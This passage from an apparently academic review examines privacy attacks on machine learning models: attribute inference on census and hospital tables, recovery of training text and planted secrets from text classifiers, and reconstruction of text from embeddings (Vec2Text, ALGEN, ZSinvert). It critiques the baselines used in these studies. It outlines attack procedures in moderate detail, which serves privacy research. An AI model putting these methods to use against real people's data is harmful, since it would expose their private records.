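Jayaraman and Evans tested whether model inversion attacks do better than filling in the missing value from similar records. They built two datasets. Census19 has about 1.7 million US census records with 12 attributes, and the target model predicts whether someone earns over $90,000 a year. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Each target model was a small neural network trained on 50,000 records.

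For the imputation baseline, they trained a separate neural network on auxiliary records to predict the private attribute from the others. They compared it with four attacks that need only queries:

- The Yeom attack tries each value, tests whether the completed record looks like a training record, and chooses the most common value that passes.
- CAI chooses the value that gives the model the most confidence in the correct label.
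- CSMIA is Mehnaz and colleagues' attack.
- WCAI multiplies CAI's confidence by the probability from imputation.

The table gives the share of people for whom each method inferred the right value.

| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
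| CAI | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| WCAI | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Imputation beat the Yeom attack in all four tests and beat CAI and CSMIA in three. CAI and CSMIA did extremely badly on race, which has seven values in Census19. The model's confidence probably depends little on race, so attacks that ignore group frequencies often choose a rare group.

Jayaraman and Evans slightly overstate their case when they conclude that earlier attacks learn nothing from the model that an attacker could not learn without it. CSMIA beat imputation by 4 points on gender in Census19, and WCAI, their own combination, beat it by between 1 and 5 points in every test. The standard deviations were below 1 point, so the model contributed something, though most of WCAI's success came from imputation.

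### What full access adds when data are scarce

An average over all records can hide the cases that matter most. If 94% of people do not have a sensitive trait, an attacker gains little by confirming that for most of them, but could do real harm by identifying the few who have it. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 training records with the private attribute removed and asked it to pick the 100 people most likely to have a particular value. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in Texas-100X (28% of patients) and Asian race in Census19 (6% of people).

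They also introduced a white-box attack that uses the activity of individual neurons. The attacker takes auxiliary records with known ethnicity and changes every "non-Hispanic" entry to "Hispanic", so only some of the records are now truthful. The attacker then runs them through the model and finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the truthful records from the altered ones. To infer a new person's ethnicity, the attacker enters it as "Hispanic" and averages the activity of those neurons, giving more weight to those that separated the records best.

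The next table shows how many of the 100 people really had the value. The combined attacks use a decision tree to merge the model's signal with imputation.

| Data | Auxiliary records | Imputation | Queries and imputation | White-box alone | White-box and imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X | 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 49 | 64 |
| Texas-100X | 500 | 39 | 42 | 52 | 51 |
| Texas-100X | 50 | 24 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
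| Census19 | 5,000 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Census19 | 500 | 25 | 27 | 82 | 85 |
| Census19 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 67 | 73 |

When an attacker had 5,000 auxiliary records, access to the model added almost nothing. With 50 or 500, white-box access helped a lot, because the model had learned patterns from 50,000 records that the attacker could not learn from so few. Queries alone were no better than picking people at random, and adding them to imputation usually helped by less than the margin of error.

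White-box access also made up for auxiliary data from the wrong population. When the 5,000 auxiliary records came from the smallest Texas hospitals, which have fewer Hispanic patients, imputation fell from 62 correct to 44, while the white-box attack alone stayed at 49. Records from the seven largest hospitals did not harm imputation, because their patients were more like those in the training set.

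The largest gap, 25 against 85 on Census19, probably exaggerates the model's value. Imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the neural network used for it was poorly suited to small samples. On Texas-100X, imputation with 50 records did worse than chance. A simpler imputation method might have been a stronger baseline.

### Individual records or population patterns

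The white-box attack also found people whom imputation missed. In Texas-100X, about 76 patients per run had a low probability of being Hispanic according to imputation but a very high white-box score. About 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% of all patients.

Jayaraman and Evans removed these 39 patients from the training set and retrained the model to test whether it had memorised their records. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. The model had evidently learned a pattern that applied to these people whether or not their records were in the training set.

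Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 did not help. The white-box attack still found 49 Hispanic patients in its top 100, and on Census19 it found 88 Asian people, up from 85. It worked about as well on people outside the training set, finding 48 and 89. Low ε protected the warfarin patients' genotypes, but the noise also made the doses much less accurate. The Census19 model kept its accuracy of 86%, so it also kept the patterns that the attack uses.

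*DeSIA* (2025), which attacks published statistics, calls the difficulty of separating these effects the "imputation issue". It replaces the private attribute with random values so that the other columns no longer predict it. If half the people get "yes" at random, imputation is right half the time, and any consistent success beyond that must come from what the attacker was given. This isolates leakage about individual records, but it also removes the real correlations, so it cannot measure the harm from population patterns.

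Comparing image reconstructions with pictures made without the target serves a similar purpose, but an imputed record is a much stronger baseline than a random face.

### Groups at higher risk

Research on inverting models of tabular data has continued, but Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, say such data has been studied far less than images. They accept that attacks usually do worse than imputation on a whole dataset, but argue that an attacker can choose the groups for which the attack works best.

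They attribute this to correlation between the private attribute and the model's output. If most high earners in a group are married, the model learns to assign higher confidence to a high income when the record lists the person as married. The attacker queries the model on each record with both values of marital status and measures the gap in confidence. Groups with larger gaps probably have stronger correlations, so the attacker targets them first. The attacker needs the other attributes and the model's confidence scores, but no auxiliary data that includes marital status.

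Kabir and colleagues tested the explanation by resampling Census19 to create training sets with different correlations. CSMIA and LOMIA became more accurate as the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.9 in magnitude. Imputation did not improve in the same way, because its auxiliary records came from the original data, which lacked the stronger correlation. The researchers also raised the correlation among women while lowering it among men, and the attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

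The resampling created much of imputation's disadvantage, because an attacker with auxiliary records from the altered population would have learned the same correlation. The experiment still shows that imputation is only as good as its auxiliary data, and that a model with a modest average risk may expose some groups much more than others.

### Why image methods transfer poorly to tables

Several features of tables make it harder to search a generator's latent codes, as the successful attacks on faces do.

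Medical and census records contain both numbers and categories. An attacker reconstructing a face image can make the jaw slightly wider and measure the effect on the target model's output, but there is no value between "widowed" and "divorced" to try. A generator can produce probabilities for the categories, but the attacker eventually has to choose one, and the target may respond quite differently to the final record than it did to the probabilities.

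Tables also lack the common layout that faces have, so an attacker cannot reuse one downloaded generator against many targets. A generator trained on Texas hospital records has no column for occupation or hours worked, so it is useless against a model that predicts income. Even two hospitals may record the same diagnosis differently.

The attacker therefore needs public records with the same columns, which are scarce for medical and financial data. When such records exist, the attacker can use them directly for imputation. If there are enough of them to train a good generator, access to the target model may add little, as the results with 5,000 auxiliary records suggest.

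The attacker also cannot tell from the output whether the attack has worked. A failed face reconstruction often looks distorted, but a record such as "age 47, divorced, nurse, 38 hours a week" looks plausible whether or not such a person exists. Researchers can check by comparing each inferred value with the true one.

The classes also differ, because an income model has only two, and a representative of either class, such as a typical high earner, does not describe any particular person. This is a good reason for attacks on tabular data to fill in missing attributes instead of generating whole records.

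Attackers can handle records that mix numeric and categorical columns when they observe more than a prediction, such as a gradient. TabLeak, which Vero, Balunović and colleagues published in 2023, is a gradient inversion attack on tabular records. The attacker starts with random records and adjusts them until they produce the observed gradient. For a categorical column, the attacker adjusts one number per category, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The search can then move gradually from "widowed" towards "divorced", and the attacker picks the most probable category at the end.

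TabLeak repeats the search from many starting points and combines the results. If the runs agree on a value, it is more likely to be right, so agreement partly replaces the visual check. The attack recovered large parts of the private records with over 90% accuracy, even when each gradient was an average over 128 records. This result does not apply to an attacker who has only a finished model, because a gradient contains thousands of numbers computed from a few particular records, while a prediction may contain only one number. Exact Shapley values can also reveal numerical attributes, because they too describe a particular person's record.

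### Attacks on released synthetic tables

Hospitals and statistical agencies sometimes publish synthetic records, generated to imitate real ones. An attacker who knows a person's age, sex and postcode, for example, can train a classifier on the synthetic records to infer that person's income or illness. This resembles attribute inference from a model, but the attacker never queries a model or sees its parameters. *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) therefore treats it as a separate problem from model inversion.

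One study tested 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing privacy-protected tables, using five datasets. The way the table was produced affected the risk much more than the choice of attack. Tables that suppress or swap some real values were the most exposed, because they still contain real data that an attacker can read. Differential privacy gave steadily more protection as ε fell below about 10, but raising ε above 10 made little difference.

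One of their attacks adapts a diffusion method for filling in missing parts of photographs. The attacker fixes the known columns and generates the hidden ones. The attack was competitive but did not consistently beat a well-tuned classifier trained separately for each hidden column. The attacker here has a whole table with the right columns, so matching data is not scarce. Even under these good conditions, a generative prior may have little advantage over ordinary prediction.

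Golob and colleagues also ran each attack on people whose records had not been used to make the synthetic table. Most of the attacks' success came from population patterns, as Jayaraman and Evans had found for trained models. But two tables that revealed the same amount about these people could differ eightfold in how much they had memorised about the people whose records were used. Tables from diffusion models mainly exposed people with unusual records, while tables with individual values suppressed mainly exposed the majority.

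## Recovering training text from text classifiers

A text classifier takes a passage and returns a label, such as the topic of an email or the number of stars a reviewer gave. Companies may train such classifiers on their customers' messages, and the attacks below try to recover this private text. Text is difficult for an attacker for the same reason as the categories in a hospital record, where there is nothing halfway between "widowed" and "divorced". Text can also have about 30,000 choices at every position.

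### Why gradients and labels help less with text

A classifier first looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a table of vectors called embeddings. The attacker can compute a gradient over these vectors and take a step along it, but the step almost always ends at a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token may return the one the attacker started from, or an unrelated one with a worse score. Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) tried this on a classifier of spoken-style commands in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, and it did about as well as picking words at random. Small errors also matter more in text than in images, because one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, while a portrait with a few hundred wrong pixels is still recognisable.

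The labels are also coarse. A rating from one to five stars carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is less than a single decimal digit. Thousands of reviews share the five-star label and have little in common except that the writer was pleased. A generic review such as "Great food, friendly staff, will come back" represents the class very well without exposing anyone.

### Steering GPT-2 towards a label

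Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, use a language model as the generative prior, much as attacks on faces use a GAN. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and a collection of unlabelled public text from the same domain. The attack works like this:

1. Count the phrases in the public text and keep the frequent ones as templates, such as "if i could give this place 0 star".
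2. Fine-tune GPT-2, a language model that anyone can download, on the public text.
3. Give GPT-2 a template and let it continue. Feed the result to the classifier and measure the loss for the chosen label.
4. Use the gradient to adjust GPT-2's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next word, and continue writing from there.

If H is the hidden state, G(H) the text GPT-2 writes from it, and p_a the classifier's probability for label a, the adjustment ΔH solves

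minimise over ΔH: −log p_a(G(H + ΔH))

The attacker can change the hidden state by any small amount, so each step no longer has to correspond to a word. A step towards a one-star rating might make "cold" more likely than "warm" after "the food was", and GPT-2 then generates the word.

The researchers tested the attack on Emotion, a set of sentences with six labels such as joy and fear, and on Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They randomly split each dataset into 80% public texts, which the attacker could use, and 20% private texts, so the public texts resembled the private ones about as closely as possible. The private texts averaged 20 tokens in Emotion and 134 in Yelp.

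The next table shows the results against BERT, a widely used language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. "Embedding search" adjusts the embeddings directly. "GPT-2 alone", the imputation baseline, uses the same templates and fine-tuned GPT-2 but not the classifier. The recovery rate is the share of the private set's tokens that the attack recovered, excluding punctuation and very common words.

| Measure | Embedding search | GPT-2 alone | Text Revealer |
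|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, recovery rate | 34% | 59% | 68% |
| Emotion, attack accuracy | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Yelp, recovery rate | 76% | 73% | 84% |
| Yelp, attack accuracy | 21% | 22% | 34% |
| Yelp, fluency score (lower is more fluent) | 4,010 | 17 | 73 |

### What GPT-2 would have written anyway

On Yelp, GPT-2 and the public reviews account for 73 of the 84 points without the classifier. The other 11 do not necessarily come from private information, because the embedding search produced gibberish and still "recovered" 76% of the tokens, more than GPT-2 alone. Apparently a private word counts wherever it appears in the output, so an attack scores well by using many different words. Steering made GPT-2's text less fluent, and it may have raised the recovery rate just by making the vocabulary more varied.

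A high overlap in vocabulary is easy to get. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) found an 82% overlap even between a set of news stories and randomly chosen Wikipedia passages.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut each template to its first 30%. Attack accuracy on Yelp fell from 34% to 18%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, while the recovery rate stayed at 84%. This also suggests that much of the attack accuracy comes from the templates. A phrase about giving a place zero stars already expresses the rating, and the attacker took it from public reviews.

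The sample outputs look more impressive than these numbers. The attack produced "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life", which the researchers matched to the private sentence "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited" by searching the private set afterwards for the longest shared sequence of words. In a large set of sentences about feelings, almost any output that starts with "i feel blessed" will have a fairly close match. Another output names a real restaurant, the Parlor in Phoenix, which also appears in a private review. Since the split was random, the public set may well have included other reviews of the same restaurant, and GPT-2 could have learned the name from those.

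BERT rated 95% of the private reviews correctly but only 64% of the public ones, so it had fitted the private reviews much more closely and did contain information about them. The experiments don't show that the attack extracted this information. A useful control would be to steer GPT-2 with a classifier trained on other reviews, which would contain just as much information about how pleased customers write. Zhou and colleagues describe the attack's output as representative of a label, not as exact inputs, which seems right.

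### Planted secrets

Parikh and colleagues avoid the question of what the prior supplied by inventing the secret. They insert a canary, a sentence such as "my pin code is" followed by random digits, into the training data and then try to recover the digits from the trained model. Their target model classifies commands by intent and tags each word with its role. The attacker has white-box access and knows the sentence's opening words and its correct labels.

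The attack uses a continuous relaxation, which treats each unknown word as a mixture of candidates, as TabLeak does with categories. For position i, the attacker keeps one adjustable number zᵢᵥ per candidate v, and turns these numbers into weights:

aᵢᵥ = exp(zᵢᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵢᵤ / T)

The classifier then receives the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings wᵥ,

eᵢ = Σᵥ aᵢᵥ wᵥ

and the attacker uses gradients to solve

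minimise over z: L(f(prefix, e₁, …, eₙ), y)

where L is the classifier's training loss and y stands for the known labels. The temperature T controls how mixed the words are. Suppose the digits 3 and 7 are the only candidates and their numbers are 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.1, where the attack starts, the classifier receives 73% of a 3 and 27% of a 7. The attacker lowers T by 0.3% at every step, and after 250 steps it is about 0.047, which makes the same mixture 89% and 11%. At the end the attacker takes the candidate with the largest weight in each position.

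The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole secret from a model trained on Snips, a collection of voice-assistant commands. Except in the first row, each figure is the best result from trying several numbers of repetitions, and the number that gave that result is in brackets.

| Length of secret | Colours ("color …") | PIN ("my pin code is …") | Phone number ("call …") |
|---|---|---|---|
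| 4, planted once | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% (10) | 50% (1,000) | 30% (10) |
| 6 | 30% (100) | 10% (1,000) | 20% (100) |
| 8 | 10% (1,000) | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% (100) | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only ten trials, so 10% means one success, and picking the best number of repetitions overstates the attack's success rate. More repetitions did not always help, and the attack generally got weaker beyond 1,000. Still, the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion, and no public corpus could have supplied them, so they came from the classifier.

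### Why planted secrets are easier to recover

The attacker in these tests knew how many words were missing and chose among ten digits or twelve colours instead of a whole vocabulary. The labels helped even more. Parikh and colleagues gave the PIN sentence the intent "PinIntent" and tagged every secret digit as part of a "canary". Presumably nothing else in the training data had that tag, so the class contained only copies of one text. A typical example of that class is therefore the secret itself, just as a typical image from a class containing one person shows that person's face. A real customer's PIN would usually be in a message that shares its label with thousands of others.

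The target was also unusually easy to attack because it was trained without two routine measures: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping, which ends training once the model no longer improves on held-out data. Either one cut full recovery to nearly zero without noticeably harming the classifier. But the researchers did not adapt the attack to these measures.

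Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, tried to recover a planted sentence from a classifier that predicts which of 100 forums a Reddit post comes from. The sentence was ten random words, which they repeated 100 times among 10,000 posts. The attacker knows most of the sentence and sees only the classifier's confidence scores. To find the last word, the attacker tries every word in the vocabulary and keeps those that give the correct forum the highest score. This needs no gradient, so it doesn't matter that words are discrete. But the coarse labels limited the attack, because the first nine words already made the classifier confident of the forum, and changing the tenth hardly affected the score.

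The researchers therefore planted decoys with the same opening but different endings in the other 99 forums, so that the last word decided the label. With decoys, the right word was among the attacker's top 100 guesses in 90% of trials, compared with 10% without them and 0.6% by chance. Even with decoys, the attack found the last two words in 30% of trials and never found the last three. Someone attacking a finished model cannot add decoys to its training data.

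Failure to recover a canary is not good evidence of safety either. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies canaries in fine-tuned language models. It finds that results depend heavily on how the researchers write the secret, and concludes that low risk under one test doesn't establish low risk under another.

### Fluent text as evidence

A better language model helps the attacker search because it generates coherent sentences instead of gibberish. But fluency, like realism in a generated face, is not evidence that the attack worked. In the Yelp results above, the most fluent text came from GPT-2 alone, which had no access to the target.

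Even a correct guess can come from the prior. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) describes a white-box attack on classifiers built from BERT. The attacker replaces the layer that predicts labels with BERT's original layer for predicting missing words, then uses the resulting model to fill a gap in a planted sentence. The attacker ranks the suggestions by the classifier's loss for the known label. For comparison, Elmahdy and Salem also took suggestions from the public BERT, which had not been trained on the sentence.

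One planted sentence, "Love makes the chest move", appeared five times in a set of Yelp reviews. Public BERT ranked the secret last word, "move", about 10th among its suggestions, while the model trained on the sentence ranked it about 289th. Sorting the whole vocabulary by the classifier's loss put it around 4,157th out of 22,413. Public BERT gave the secret word a better rank for 10 of the 14 planted sentences, but did worse on some of the random ones, where knowing English helps little. A test of text recovery therefore needs either secrets that a language model cannot guess or a baseline that uses the same language model without access to the target.

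### Newer attacks and the access they need

Zhou and colleagues' survey covers work up to 2026, but the only attacks it describes on text classifiers are Text Revealer and the canary attack from 2022. Relaxation methods have improved since then. With white-box access, the method in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovers inputs of up to 17 tokens exactly. However, it recovers an input that a language model has processed, not the model's training data. It also uses the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, while a star-rating classifier returns five numbers.

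Morris and colleagues attack classifiers whose owners publish the weights. The attacker needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and a large public corpus. The attacker uses the classifier to label the public passages, then chooses a set whose combined effect in training would move the old weights towards the new ones. The attack selects existing passages because it cannot use gradients to optimize words directly. With 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way, a new classifier of news topics reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the benchmark. The weights evidently contain a lot of information about what the model learned from the private data. But vocabulary overlap rose only from 82% to 85%, and every passage the attacker selects was already public.

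*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reconstructs the training text of classifiers built on large language models, but it is a gradient inversion attack, so the attacker needs gradients computed on that text, not just the finished classifier.

Developers now also fine-tune language models to write the label as text. Such a model can still generate other text, so an attacker can prompt it to continue a private document. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) on models trained for several tasks, including sorting synthetic financial documents into 52 categories. The attack requires only query access to the model, but the attacker must know the exact words that come before a name, perhaps from an anonymised copy of the document. This is closer to training-data extraction than to inversion, and a service that returned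 only the category would block it.

Fine-tuning on the financial documents increased the leakage of every kind of personal detail tested, even though the details appeared only in the inputs and never in the answers the model learned to give. The researchers also tested models that wrote follow-up plans from hospital records, and the results show why it matters to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. In this test, the attacker also had the first letter of each name. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, though the number of distinct names stayed at 15. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Since the larger model made those 83 before it was fine-tuned on the records, it presumably relied on the context, the first letter and a general knowledge of German names.

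## Text recovered from embeddings and language-model outputs

A star-rating classifier returns a few scores, which thousands of reviews may share, while an embedding model returns hundreds of numbers that depend on the whole text. Companies use embeddings to search documents by embedding each document and query, then returning the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Chatbots often use this kind of search to find documents to add to a language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A company may keep its documents and send only their embeddings to an outside firm that runs a vector database, assuming that nobody can read the embeddings.

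The attacker has one of these embeddings, perhaps because they run the database or have broken into it, and wants to recover the original text. The model has processed this private text but usually was not trained on it.

GTR-base, a publicly downloadable embedding model, represents a text as 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision. A 32-token text (roughly 25 words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 32 × 15 = 480 bits. The embedding is therefore large enough to encode the exact wording, although a model trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings could have discarded that wording.

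An attacker who can query the embedding model can check a guess at the original text by embedding it and computing its cosine similarity to the stolen embedding. If the similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts rarely share an embedding. An attacker reconstructing a face from a classifier can't check the result this way.

### Decoding an embedding in one pass

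*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) describes an attack called GEIA. The attacker collects auxiliary sentences similar to the private ones, queries the embedding model with each, and trains GPT-2 to generate each sentence from its embedding. GPT-2 receives the embedding in place of a first word.

In one test, the attacker trained on about 133,000 sentences from PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, and attacked other sentences from the same set. For an imputation baseline, Li and colleagues fine-tuned another GPT-2 on the same sentences and gave it the first word of each private sentence but no embedding. ROUGE-L, the second measure in the table, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

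| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GEIA, range over five embedding models | 16–23 | 56–65 |
| GPT-2 with the first word | 0.2 | 13 |
| GPT-2 with the first word and the earlier conversation | 3 | 22 |

Most of the recovered wording therefore came from the embedding. GEIA was worse at recovering the names of people, places and organisations. It recovered 28% to 56% of them in PersonaChat, but only 15% to 18% in sentences from Wikipedia. For a question about the population of Fresno, most of its ten reconstructions were about the population of "the city", and only three contained the name Fresno.

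### Guessing and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, get much closer to the exact words by using the embedding model to correct each guess. Their attack, Vec2Text, needs query access but no gradients. With φ for the embedding model and e for the stolen embedding, it looks for the text that solves

maximise over x: cos(φ(x), e)

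The attacker trains two language models, one to make a first guess and one to correct it:

1. The first model reads e and writes a guess x.
2. The attacker queries the embedding model with x and gets ê = φ(x).
3. The second model, the corrector, reads e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of x, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to 50 rounds.

In an example from the paper, the private text was a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the name right but little else.

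| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The last correction added only a comma, after which the whole sentence matched.

A stronger version keeps b guesses at once. In each round, the corrector writes b new versions of each guess, and the attacker embeds all b² and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to e. Morris and colleagues tried values of b up to 8. At b = 8, the attack would take 64 queries per round and 3,200 over 50 rounds.

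Training takes far more queries, about 10 million in all. The attacker embeds 5 million public passages to train the first model, then embeds that model's guess for each passage to train the corrector. At 2023 prices, OpenAI charged only about $35 to embed 5 million passages of 70 tokens each. The slowest model took two days to train on four graphics processors.

The next table shows results for private texts from the same collection as the training passages. The OpenAI model is text-embedding-ada-002, and "search" means the version that keeps several guesses.

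| Embedding model and texts | Average tokens | BLEU, first guess | BLEU, 50 rounds with search | Exact, 50 rounds | Exact, 50 rounds with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia | 32 | 32 | 97 | 41% | 92% |
| OpenAI, web passages | 32 | 26 | 83 | 15% | 61% |
| OpenAI, web passages | 81 | 17 | 55 | 3% | 8% |

A one-pass GPT-2 decoder like GEIA's scored a BLEU of 1 on the same Wikipedia passages, with no exact matches. Longer texts are harder to recover because the embedding stays the same size and a single wrong token rules out an exact match. Even at 81 tokens, Vec2Text recovered most of the words.

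Chance can't plausibly explain an exact match of 32 tokens, and two further experiments confirm that the information came from the embedding. Without search, a corrector given the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4% for one without it. Starting from random tokens instead of the first model's guess made little difference, with 50% of texts recovered exactly after 20 rounds, compared with 52%.

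### Texts from other sources

Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on search collections it had not trained on. Scores fell, partly because many of these texts were longer. Among passages of similar length, BLEU was 60 on MS MARCO, the collection of web passages that the attack had apparently trained on, and 45 on FEVER, which consists of Wikipedia passages. The passages averaged 72 and 73 tokens, respectively. Short questions from Quora, averaging 16 tokens, scored 96, and the attack recovered 66% of them exactly.

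Counting only exact matches can understate the harm of an inversion attack. Vec2Text recovered 26% of 32-token hospital notes exactly, but 89% of the full names in them. Its first guess, before any corrections, recovered 11% of the names, so it needed the corrections to recover most of them. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records in which researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones.

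Elaasar and Lopes (2026) got much lower figures for newer commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, they retrained Vec2Text for embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, and for GTR. They attacked 800 texts of each kind, 60 to 80 characters long, and ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when counting exact matches.

| Texts | GTR | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral |
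|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The 9% for GTR on Wikipedia is compatible with the earlier 92% because Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction instead of 50 and kept only one guess. They also trained on general web text and made two passes through the data instead of 100. Their figures are closer to what an attacker gets with modest effort.

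The health texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom", and many probably followed stock patterns that a language model can easily complete. The results for these texts therefore do not mean that medical records are especially exposed. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding, so they did not measure how much the stock patterns helped.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GTR on 1,000 to 20,000 texts, then used Vec2Text to try to reconstruct those texts from their embeddings. The table gives the BLEU scores.

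| Texts used for fine-tuning | Film-review sentences | News stories | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

As in their tests on faces, they attribute the decline to weaker memorisation. But Vec2Text also works on texts that the embedding model never trained on, so memorisation cannot be the main reason it works. Fine-tuning on more texts may also have changed the model more and left less of the wording in its embeddings. Running the same attack on texts left out of the fine-tuning would distinguish between these explanations.

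### A small leak and no queries

Vec2Text needs millions of queries to the model that produced the embeddings. An attacker who finds a leaked database may not know which model that is, or may have no account with the company that sells it. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) assume in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* that the attacker cannot query the model but has 8,000 leaked texts with their embeddings.

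The attacker builds a surrogate from a public embedding model and a small extra layer, which learns to reproduce the leaked embeddings and the similarities between them. A discriminator learns to distinguish the surrogate's embeddings from the leaked ones, while the surrogate learns to make them indistinguishable. The attacker can then embed any amount of public text with the surrogate and train a decoder on the results. The decoder should also work on real embeddings.

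For OpenAI embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, this raised ROUGE-L to 22, from 14 for a decoder trained only on the leak. For news stories, the score rose from 6 to 13. With a different embedding model and only 500 leaked texts, the attack scored 14 on the Wikipedia sentences, and the decoder alone scored 6. These scores are low, and the reconstructions usually share a topic and some words with the original.

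The results on hospital notes look far better. With 4,000 leaked notes, the attack recovered the patient's age 99% of the time and the disease 79% of the time. But the published examples differ from the original notes by only one or two synonyms, such as "past" for "history" or "woman" for "female". To get more training examples, Huang and colleagues had a language model copy the leaked texts, changing at most two words in each. The resemblance between these copies and the published examples suggests that some test notes, or near-duplicates of them, may have been in the leaked set. If so, the figures overstate how well the attack works on new patients.

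### Aligning two embedding models

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, need fewer leaked texts because they do most of the training on an embedding model of their own. The attacker first trains a decoder for that model on 150,000 public texts. They then embed the leaked texts with their own model and look for a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into theirs:

minimise over W: ‖E_V W − E_A‖²

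Each row of E_V is a leaked embedding, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of the same text. Finding W is an ordinary least squares problem, so the attacker can compute it directly. To recover the text from a new embedding, the attacker multiplies it by W and passes the result to the decoder.

With 1,000 leaked texts, ALGEN achieved ROUGE-L scores between 38 and 46 for six embedding models, including 41 for both OpenAI models. Random vectors scored 7, so the embeddings supplied most of the recovered wording. Vec2Text, trained on the same 1,000 texts, scored between 10 and 17. ALGEN is limited by its decoder, which scored only 54 on embeddings from the attacker's own model.

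Chen and colleagues also say that a single leaked text is enough for a partly successful attack, with a ROUGE-L of about 10. The mathematics does not support this. If the leaked text has embedding v in the victim's model and a in the attacker's, the least-squares solution converts any other embedding u into

uW = (u · v / ‖v‖²) a

With a single leaked text, the converted embedding is always a multiple of that text's embedding, so the private text can change only the length and sign of what the decoder receives. A ROUGE-L score of 10 probably reflects common words that any two English texts share. With 30 leaked texts, the converted embeddings can vary in at most 30 directions, and ROUGE-L rises above 20.

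### Searching without training examples

Other attackers can query the embedding model but have no leaked texts. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, which uses an ordinary language model to propose text and the embedding model to score it. The language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story". At each position, the attacker keeps the 30 best partial texts, extends each with the 30 most likely next tokens, and scores all 900 by their similarity to the stolen embedding. The attacker then asks the language model for a sentence similar to the best result and searches again, usually nine times.

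After each round, another language model combines the candidates into a more accurate text. Zhang and colleagues trained this second model on reconstructions of only 400 documents, all from one embedding model, and it also improved results for three others. An attacker can therefore use ZSinvert on a new embedding model without retraining it.

The reconstructions are much rougher than Vec2Text's. On 32-token web passages, their token F1 score was between 50 and 60. This score combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered, and a score in this range is little evidence of correct word order. In Morris and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia passages, an older attack that recovers an unordered set of words had an F1 of 51 but a BLEU of 0.3.

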